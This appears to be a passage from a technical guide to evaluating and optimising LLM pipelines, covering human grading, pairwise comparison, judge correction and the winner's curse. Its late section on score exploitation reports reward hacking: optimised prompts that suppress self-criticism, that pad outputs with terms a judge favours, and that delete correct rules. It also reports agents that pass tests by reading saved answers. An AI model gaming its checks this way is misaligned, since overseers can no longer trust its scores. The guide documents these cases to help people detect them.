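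Human grading also slows the search down. A grader who reads carefully for five hours a day finishes one and a half trials a day, so 30 trials take four working weeks. TPE needs the grades from each trial before it can continue, while random search can generate all 3,000 answers at once, so graders can also read them in mixed order.

### Graders disagree and change their minds

Human grades contain errors too. On the biology answers, the non-experts' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 19% of the scale, although the rubric only asked whether each listed point was present.

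Graders' random mistakes make configurations look more alike than they are. Suppose one configuration gives good answers 80% of the time and another 70%, and graders get one answer in ten wrong in either direction. The measured pass rates are then 74% and 66%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. Differences in strictness between graders do more damage. If a lenient person grades the first 15 configurations and a strict one grades the rest, the search will be biased toward the first 15. Each grader should therefore grade answers from every configuration.

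A single grader's standards can also change during grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading. The researchers watched nine practitioners build an evaluation, in most cases for a prompt that extracts names from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns.

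Participants also interpreted the same written criterion differently. All of them had a rule against hashtags in the output, but one meant that the program should ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. One participant failed some outputs only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

A study of nine people using one tool on a borrowed task can't show how common drift is, but other work also suggests that it occurs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that domain experts and lay users revised their criteria after seeing outputs. It leaves open whether they were discovering what they wanted or adapting to the examples they saw. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) points out that graders who give numerical scores must also compare outputs across score levels to learn what separates one level from the next.

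Drift is worse for a search than for a single evaluation. If a grader becomes five points stricter over 30 trials and reads them in order, the last configuration looks five points worse than an equally good first one. TPE will then avoid whatever settings the later trials had in common. The best protection is to read a varied sample first, settle the criteria before grading and keep them fixed. If the criteria must change halfway through, the grader has to regrade the earlier answers, which takes 33 hours for ten trials.

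### Asking which of two answers is better

Many people find it easier to choose between two answers than to decide whether one answer deserves a 6 or a 7. The same seems to hold for LLMs. In tests of *LILO* (2025), a method that optimises using feedback in ordinary language, an LLM's pairwise choices led to better results than its direct scores. Comparisons are also less affected by one form of drift, because a grader who becomes stricter over time will judge both answers more strictly.

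Comparing answers in pairs doesn't reduce the amount of reading. If a comparison takes four minutes, graders can make 1,500 comparisons in 100 hours, and they have to read 3,000 answers to do it. Any reduction has to come from choosing the right pairs to compare.

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each configuration a hidden quality *u* and assumes that

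$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

If two options have equal quality, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. A program then finds the qualities that best explain the graders' choices. Suppose A beats B in seven of ten comparisons and B beats C in eight of ten. The estimated differences are 0.85 and 1.39, which add up to about 2.2, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time even though nobody has compared them. This only works if one number can describe quality. If some graders care about brevity and others about detail, A may beat B, B may beat C and C may still beat A.

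Preferential Bayesian optimisation also uses the similarity between configurations. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes it, a Gaussian process models the hidden quality *f* over the whole search space, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(A) - f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is the noise in people's choices. The optimiser uses this model to pick the pair whose comparison should be most informative. A comparison between retrieving three chunks and retrieving nine then also provides some evidence about six, which Bradley-Terry would treat as unrelated. This suits a few numeric settings and a few dozen comparisons. With many settings or many comparisons, the Gaussian process needs too much computation and memory.

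Duelling bandits are the pairwise version of the bandits that AutoRAG-HP uses. Each round compares two options and records only which one wins. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to prompts. A small neural network predicts each prompt's quality from its embedding, and the program retrains it on all the choices so far. For each pair, the program first picks the prompt with the highest predicted quality. It picks the second after adding a bonus for uncertainty to the predictions, so the second tends to be a promising prompt unlike those already tried.

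In examples published by Lin and colleagues, a prompt for finding antonyms rose from 45% accuracy to 70% after ten comparisons, one for sorting words rose from 40% to 85% after 60, and one for picking the larger animal rose from 30% to 100% after 120. At four minutes each, 120 comparisons would take eight hours, which many teams could spare. But Lin and colleagues simulated the choices instead of asking people. They calculated both prompts' accuracy on a validation set and drew the winner at random, with better odds for the more accurate prompt. A real user sees one answer from each prompt and may change criteria along the way. When they made the simulated choices noisier, the method's advantage shrank, and with enough noise all the methods did about equally well.

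Later work mostly uses an LLM instead of people to choose between outputs. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) start some tasks with 50 prompts, which make 1,225 possible pairs. Their program records the wins for each pair and uses them to draw a plausible win rate at random. It picks a prompt that seems to beat the most others, then the opponent most likely to beat that prompt, leaving out opponents the prompt has already clearly beaten. At intervals, an LLM writes a variation on the current leader. With 50 comparisons per round, this found better prompts than random pairing did. *PrefPO* (2026) also has an LLM choose between outputs, and uses the LLM's written comments to improve the prompt.

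When a model replaces human graders, the accuracy of its judgments again becomes a problem. On a geometry task with 20 prompts, Wu and colleagues' program found the best prompt by the fourth round when it used a perfect judge. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the program's top choice stayed around sixth to eighth best, because Llama was barely better than chance when two answers differed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was much more accurate in these cases and led to better prompts.

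Matters of taste are harder because there is no correct answer for a stronger model to work out. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. Some of the disagreement must come from people differing among themselves. If the judge made errors at that rate and they were all random, a true win rate of 60% would look like 54%, and detecting it would take nearly eight times as many comparisons. If the errors are systematic, for example because the judge prefers confident answers, more comparisons only make the wrong result look more certain.

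### Correcting a judge with a few human grades

Prediction-powered inference uses people to measure the judge's error instead of asking them to grade everything. The judge grades a large set of answers. People grade a small random sample, the judge grades that sample too, and the average difference between them corrects the judge's overall score:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_N + \left(\bar{Y}_n - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

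The first term is the judge's average on *N* answers without human grades. The other two terms are the people's average and the judge's average on the *n* answers that both graded.

Suppose the judge gives a configuration an average score of 0.80 on 1,000 answers. On another 100, chosen at random from the same source, it also gives 0.80, but people give the same answers 0.72. The judge scores 0.08 too high, so the corrected score is 0.80 − 0.08, or 0.72. If the judge had given the 100 answers 0.84, the correction would be 0.12 and the corrected score 0.68. The judge's higher score on the 100 would suggest that they were easier than the 1,000, so the people's average would be too high as well.

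In the first case, people alone would also have arrived at 0.72. What the judge can add is precision. The variance of the corrected score is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

where σ_f² is the variance of the judge's grades and σ_ε² is the variance of the difference between human and judge. With 1,000 judge grades the first part is tiny. The second depends on how consistent the judge's errors are. A judge that marks every essay exactly half a point too high is easy to correct, because every human grade reveals the same error. A judge that is right on average but unpredictable on single answers is of little use here.

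For pass-or-fail grades, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives σ_ε² from the judge's error rates. It equals the share of answers on which judge and people disagree, minus the square of the gap between their averages. Two judges can therefore have the same averages of 0.80 and 0.72 and differ greatly in value:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, people fail | 10 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
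| Judge fails, people pass | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Squared correlation with people, ρ² | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Standard error, 100 human grades alone | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Standard error, plain correction | 3.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Standard error, tuned correction | 3.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Human grades needed for the same precision without a judge | 176 | 106 |

With judge B, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the judge. The tuned version, known as PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the judge's grades by a weight, which is about 0.70 for judge A and 0.25 for judge B. Its variance is

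$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

where σ_Y² is the variance of the human grades. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the number of human grades needed falls by a share of about ρ². Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this as a rule of thumb: a ρ² of 0.5 halves the grading.

### When the correction is worth using

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the method in simulations. The savings became worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where the human grades were as informative as roughly one and a half times as many grades without the judge. Below 0.2, using the judge was not worth the effort. For pass-or-fail grades, ρ² values of 0.4 and 0.2 correspond to Cohen's kappas of about 0.6 and 0.4.

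The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 found a false difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, well above the accepted rate of 5%. This can happen when a judge has a small bias towards one of the systems.

For the same reason, each configuration needs its own human grades. Arawjo illustrates this with synthetic data on a tool that gives feedback after practice job interviews. A new prompt makes the feedback plainer and shorter, but the judge gives longer answers higher scores. On 60 interviews, the judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one on a 25-point scale. After a person grades 15 answers from each version, the corrected scores are 1.43 points higher for the new version, close to the true gain of 1.5 built into the data. A correction measured only on the old version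 would have missed this gain.

Grading every configuration quickly adds up to many hours. Arawjo recommends 30 or more human grades per configuration and accepts no fewer than 15. Collecting 30 grades for each of 30 configurations takes 30 hours, and even with judge A the standard error is about six points, which is too large to rank good configurations. Collecting 100 grades for each of four finalists takes just over 13 hours and gives a much clearer result.

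To help compare two configurations, a judge must be able to tell which did better on the same question. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the saving in human annotation is about the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A judge that recognises hard questions may correlate well with people on each configuration and still be poor at choosing between the two. On six machine-translation datasets, grading the two systems on different texts instead of the same ones raised the variance by 11% to 167% on average, even with the correction. In the same study, intervals based only on an LLM judge's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%, while the corrected intervals came close to 95%.

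The method has three other limits that matter for a search:

- It needs many answers without human grades. For an agent that costs $3.26 per task, 1,000 extra runs cost $3,260 per configuration, which would pay for 54 hours of grading at $60 an hour. If the team has only 100 answers and grades them all, the judge adds nothing.
- The human-graded answers must be a random sample. Picking the interesting ones, or letting an optimiser decide what people grade next, breaks the simple formula. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to comparisons chosen during a search, but most earlier work assumes a fixed sample.
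- The team can't use the same grades to improve the judge. A judge tuned on those answers will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, so the correction will be too small. The roughly 80 ratings that Ryan and colleagues use to build a metric would have to be separate from the ones that correct it.

### A protocol for grading the finalists

Most teams will do best to search with the automatic score they have, even if it is rough, and use human graders only at the end. The score is a filter, so it just has to avoid discarding good configurations.

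1. Cut the field to three or four. Automatic checks remove configurations that break rules, and the judge ranks the rest. The finalists should differ clearly, since people can't see the effect of a slightly different chunk overlap. One of them should be the current system or a sensible default.
2. Draw 50 new questions at random and run every finalist on all of them.
3. Settle the criteria on 20 practice answers that include all the finalists. The graders discuss their disagreements, fix the wording and leave these answers out of the result.
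4. Hide the source. The graders see no model names, prices or response times, and a script removes differences in layout that users would never see.
5. Shuffle all 200 answers together. Tiredness and drift then affect every finalist about equally. If the graders compare pairs instead, the script also randomises which answer comes first.
6. Check the graders. A second person grades 50 of the answers, and ten answers appear twice to show whether the first grader's standards have moved.
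7. Reveal which configuration wrote which answer only after all the grades are in.

At two minutes per answer, the 200 main grades take 6 hours and 40 minutes. One person's practice round, the second opinions and the repeats add 2 hours and 40 minutes, bringing the total to 9 hours and 20 minutes instead of 100 hours. The rough score could eliminate the best configuration before anyone reads its answers. As a quick precaution, someone can read five answers from a few of the rejected configurations, especially any that the judge and a simpler metric ranked very differently.

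### When an expert should replace the search

For long research reports, even comparing a few finalists takes many hours. If a report takes an hour to read, grading ten reports from each of four finalists takes 40 hours. An expert could instead read five reports, find that they rely on weak sources, change the instructions and retrieval settings, and read five more. That takes ten hours of reading, and the changes address a fault the expert has seen.

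Expert judgment is also better when the graders still disagree after discussing the criteria, because the search has no stable objective. Arawjo advises against mixing human and LLM grades when people can't reach substantial agreement among themselves. If one person's taste is the standard, as with a magazine editor, that person can often write down their preferences in an afternoon, while a search would need hundreds of comparisons to infer them.

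The number of outputs matters too. A law firm that drafts 20 contracts a month still needs a lawyer to read every one, whatever a search finds, and the lawyer's corrections show what to change next.

An expert who has just rewritten a prompt is likely to prefer the new version, so the comparison should still be blind. A colleague can mix five old outputs with five new ones and remove the labels in a few minutes.

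## Checking that the winning configuration is really better

A configuration can win a search without being any better than the default. It may have been lucky with the questions or on one particular run, and a search that keeps the highest of many scores tends to keep lucky ones. The judge may also overrate its answers. More questions reduce the effect of luck but don't correct the judge, so the two problems need different checks.

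### Standard errors and paired comparisons

The standard error of an accuracy is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the one that the configuration would reach on an unlimited supply of similar questions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. For an accuracy of 70% on 100 questions, it is 4.6 points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

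If the judge gives partial credit, the variance of the grades replaces *p*(1 − *p*) and is usually smaller. On 41 development questions about AI papers, Orbach and colleagues found a standard error of at most 0.03 for the judge's scores, whereas right-or-wrong grades could have had a standard error of 0.08. The worst and best of their 162 configurations scored 0.36 and 0.62 on those questions, so those two clearly differ, but two configurations 0.03 apart may not.

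Comparing two configurations on the same questions gives a more precise result than these separate errors suggest. Suppose A gets 74 of 100 questions right and B gets 68:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 64 | 10 |
| A wrong | 4 | 22 |

If A and B had answered different questions, the standard error of the six-point difference would be 6.4 points. But on 86 of these questions they had the same result, so only the other 14 can separate them. The paired standard error is

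$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{q - d^2}{n}}$$

where *q* is the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right (0.14) and *d* is the difference in accuracy (0.06). This comes to 3.7 points.

Even so, A's lead isn't convincing. McNemar's test treats each of the 14 questions as a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would happen 18% of the time by chance. The comparison would need about 300 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming a true six-point lead, and about 1,200 for a three-point lead.

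Prompts can differ on many more questions than this. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports experiments in which LLMs rewrote their own instructions, and *q* − *d*² ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2. At those values, the standard error of a difference is 4 to 11 points with 16 questions and 1 to 3 points with 256.

### One configuration, two scores

The same configuration can get different scores on the same questions. AutoRAG's published results happen to include an example, because the program scored the winning prompt-making module once when choosing it and again, with identical settings, as part of the final pipeline:

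| Metric | Winner, first run | Winner, second run | Losing module |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (G-Eval, 1 to 5) | 3.8505 | 3.8037 | 3.7874 |
| METEOR | 0.3235 | 0.3246 | 0.3142 |
| ROUGE | 0.3093 | 0.3054 | 0.3055 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.9196 | 0.9186 | 0.9221 |

The judge's two scores for the winner differ by 0.047, and the winner led the other module by 0.063. Using the second run instead of the first would have cut that lead to 0.016 and put the other module very slightly ahead on ROUGE.

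Kim and colleagues set the LLM's temperature to 0, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness from its output. METEOR and ROUGE are fixed calculations, so the changes in those scores mean the LLM wrote different answers the second time. Kim and colleagues correctly call the differences minimal, but the difference between the two modules was also minimal.

Repeating each question reduces this kind of noise. Suppose a configuration always gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. Its accuracy is 70%, and two runs typically differ by 3.2 points. If we compare two five-run averages instead, the typical difference falls to 1.4 points.

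Repeating a run does not correct for a set of 100 questions that happens to be unusually easy or hard. Five runs on the same questions lower the standard error of the accuracy only from 4.6 points to 4.1, while one run on 500 different questions lowers it to 2.0 with the same number of answers. New questions are therefore a better use of money than repeats, which make sense only when a team has run out of questions.

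### The best of 30 scores is too high

Suppose a search tries 30 configurations on 100 questions, and all 30 have a true accuracy of 70%. There is nothing for the search to find. But if the errors in the scores are independent, the highest of 30 scores is on average 2.04 standard errors above the truth:

$$\text{expected best score} = 0.70 + 2.04 \times 0.046 \approx 0.79$$

The search appears to have gained nine points, but all of them will disappear on new questions. This effect is called the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of trials. The expected best score rises from 0.77 with 10 trials to 0.81 with 100.

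In practice the errors are not independent, because every configuration answers the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all 30 scores together, which doesn't help any one configuration to win. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two configurations, the formula becomes

$$\text{expected best score} = 0.70 + 2.04 \times 0.046 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The expected best score is 0.77 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.74 when ρ is 0.8. If all 30 configurations always passed the same 60 questions, always failed the same 20 and guessed on the rest, as in the example above, ρ would be 0.76 and the expected best score about 0.75.

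Most searches include some configurations that really are better than others. In that case, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang estimate how much with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the parents' advantage the offspring will inherit:

$$\text{true lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \text{measured lead}$$

The apparent lead and the real lead are both measured against the average configuration. *s* is the standard deviation of the true accuracies, and *e* is the standard error of a score, excluding the error that all configurations share. With 100 questions, an *s* of 3 points and an *e* of 4.6 points, only 30% of the apparent lead is real. The best of 30 configurations would appear about 11 points better than average but really be about 3.4 points better. With 1,000 questions, it would appear 6.8 points better and really be 5.5 points better.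 The larger set makes the reported score more accurate and also helps the search choose a better configuration.

### What optimisers report and what they gain

Hu and Tang measured the effect by scoring prompts on 600 held-out questions. In each round, an LLM wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small development set. The final development score was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out accuracy with 16 development questions, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. Each figure is an average over eight runs, and Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses in advance.

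They then tested GEPA and MIPROv2 on three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by topic (Banking77), and school maths problems (GSM8K). These are average gains in points over five runs with 16 development questions:

| Optimiser | Task | Gain on development questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, basic starting prompt | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
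| GEPA, basic starting prompt | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, basic starting prompt | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, restarted from its own best prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, restarted from its own best prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 |

A gain of 25 points on 16 questions is only four more right answers. With 256 development questions, the two restarted searches showed gains of 3.0 and 3.7 points, but only 0.8 and 1.9 points of those gains, respectively, were real. Agrawal and colleagues measured their published gains for GEPA on separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on them.

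A larger development set did not always lead to a better prompt. With the same budget of 2,250 runs on TREC, GEPA's real gain was 18.5 points with 16 development questions, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256. Scoring a prompt on the small set took so few runs that GEPA could collect 91 candidates instead of 9. MIPROv2 chose from much the same list of instructions either way, and the larger set raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 points with 16 questions to 11.4 with 256. A small development set can be good enough for finding a prompt, even though its scores are useless for judging how good that prompt is.

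Requiring statistical significance before accepting each change made the results worse. On TREC, the two models' real gains were 7.4 and 12.3 points smaller than when every change that scored better was kept, because most real improvements don't reach significance on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang had more success scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the search had not used. This took 128 extra runs, a tenth of the search budget, and removed the average bias. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

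### Development and held-out results in retrieval searches

To find out how many questions a retrieval search needs, Chen and colleagues varied the number of HotpotQA questions from 20 to 5,000. They ran TPE and the cross-entropy method five times at each size, with 30 trials per search. With 20 questions, the results varied a lot from one search to the next, especially for TPE. The results became steadier at around 100 to 200 questions, and larger sets added little.

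Results can be steady even if the search hasn't found the best configuration. An accuracy of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a search using that many questions can reliably find a good group of configurations, but not the best one in the group.

Orbach and colleagues ran all 162 configurations on both the development and the held-out questions, so they could measure how much users lose when they choose a configuration by its development score. They took the configuration with the best development score and compared its held-out score with the highest held-out score of any configuration. The gap between these scores overstates the loss, because the highest of 162 scores on 30 or 150 held-out questions is also partly luck, and nobody could have known in advance which configuration would get it.

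For most users, the more relevant comparison is with the configuration they started from. Ten trials raised the held-out score by up to 20% over the first configuration tried. The search never saw the held-out questions, so the gains can't come from fitting to them, but the same metric scored both sets.

A team with too few questions for a separate held-out set can split them at random, choose the winner on one half and score it on the other, then repeat this with new splits and average the results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this method that also gives confidence intervals. In tests on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the winner's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and the optimiser.

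Luck explains only part of that gap. The reference is an average of the shortlisted configurations with nearly equal weights. A configuration that scores 40% counts only 1.1 times as much as one that scores 30%, so a good winner ought to beat the reference. The same experiment includes the plain version of the method, which tests the top scorer from one half on the other half. The winner's score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above that result, and this difference is probably closer to the true size of the winner's curse here.

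*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies a correction to the scores on LLM leaderboards and finds that it reduces their inflation but leaves nearly tied models hard to rank. When two configurations are that close, the one that is cheaper to run is usually the better choice.

### When the search exploits the score

A held-out set protects against lucky scores, but not against a judge that rewards the wrong thing. If the judge gives extra marks for certain phrases, a prompt that adds them will score higher on new questions too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses the term overoptimisation for cases where the score goes up while an independent assessment of quality goes down. A prompt that exploits the judge can also raise the score without changing quality.

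*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) measures this by running GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one task, a model has to connect two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, then list every reason its links might be invalid. An LLM judge reads the whole response, so a model that admits a weak link risks losing marks. GEPA found prompts that made the model avoid criticising itself.

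Biddulph and Carroll assessed quality separately, by judging the chain without the commentary and checking whether the self-criticism was genuine. They also had an LLM remove the harmful instructions from the finished prompts:

| Prompt | Quality (0 to 1) | Responses without proper self-criticism |
|---|---|---|
| As GEPA wrote it | 0.39 | 47% |
| After removing instructions that discourage self-criticism | 0.49 | 25% |
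| After removing anything that looks like a loophole | 0.41 | 43% |

The general clean-up achieved little because the LLM did not flag an instruction to leave out criticism as a problem. It had no information that every user message asked for criticism. Anyone who reviews an optimised prompt therefore needs to know what users ask for.

These figures show what can happen, but not how often. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose flawed scores, and in these runs they told the LLM that wrote the prompts to look for loopholes. Without that suggestion, GEPA found the loophole much less often in two of the three tasks.

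Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports cases from optimisers in commercial use, where nobody was trying to produce them:

- One system had to find problems in contracts and explain them. The optimiser noticed that the judge favoured certain terms and made the system put them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding the problems.
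- Another optimiser was improving a judge's prompt and replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable to the scoring program, which gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. That was slightly closer to the human scores than the original judge had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the broken prompt won.
- A wrong label marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt to agree with the label.
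- Agents with access to files found saved answers from earlier evaluations and passed all 47 cases. Without that access, they passed 68.1%.

This is one engineer's report, based on single runs and mostly small sets of cases, so the mechanisms are more informative than the percentages. The contract systems graded on their explanations had at most 19 cases each. If the first example comes from one of those sets, 23.1% must be 3 of 13 cases and 80.0% something like 12 of 15. The two rates would then come from different numbers of cases, and the size of the jump would be very uncertain.

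A search over a fixed list of LLMs can exploit a judge too, by keeping the model whose style the judge prefers.

### A checklist before deployment

1. Compare the winner with the default on held-out questions, and report the paired difference with its standard error. Wahi's held-out sets mostly had four to eight cases, so a single case was worth 12 to 25 points. Even on the largest set, with 19 held-out cases, the improvement of 10.5 points was only two cases. The team should also use the held-out set only once. If it rejects the winner and goes back for another, the held-out questions have become development questions.

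2. Run both configurations at least three times on some of the questions. If the scores change by as much as the winner's lead, the comparison needs more questions or more repeats.

3. Add the winner of a random search with the same number of trials. If it does as well on the held-out questions, the search may still have been worthwhile, but the more complicated optimiser was not. The comparison has to be with the best random configuration, not the average one.

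4. Score the saved answers with a second metric that is likely to make different mistakes, such as a judge from another company or blind human grades for 50 answers. A large gain on the objective with no gain on the second metric is a reason to read the answers before deploying anything.

5. Read what the search changed. Long prompts are hard to check, but Biddulph and Carroll found that an LLM could cut optimised prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the score. Some harmful instructions look harmless. One prompt told the model to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. The reviewer should also look for parsing errors and default scores in the logs. Wahi recommends adding a case that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score reveals a leak.

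6. Test again when the model, the documents or the users' questions change. Barker and colleagues warn that the best configuration for one task may not be the best for another. The check is cheap if the team keeps the held-out questions and the default configuration. At the earlier prices for a RAG system with a strong judge, running both configurations on 300 questions costs about $16. Before the new test, someone has to update any reference answers that the new documents have made wrong.
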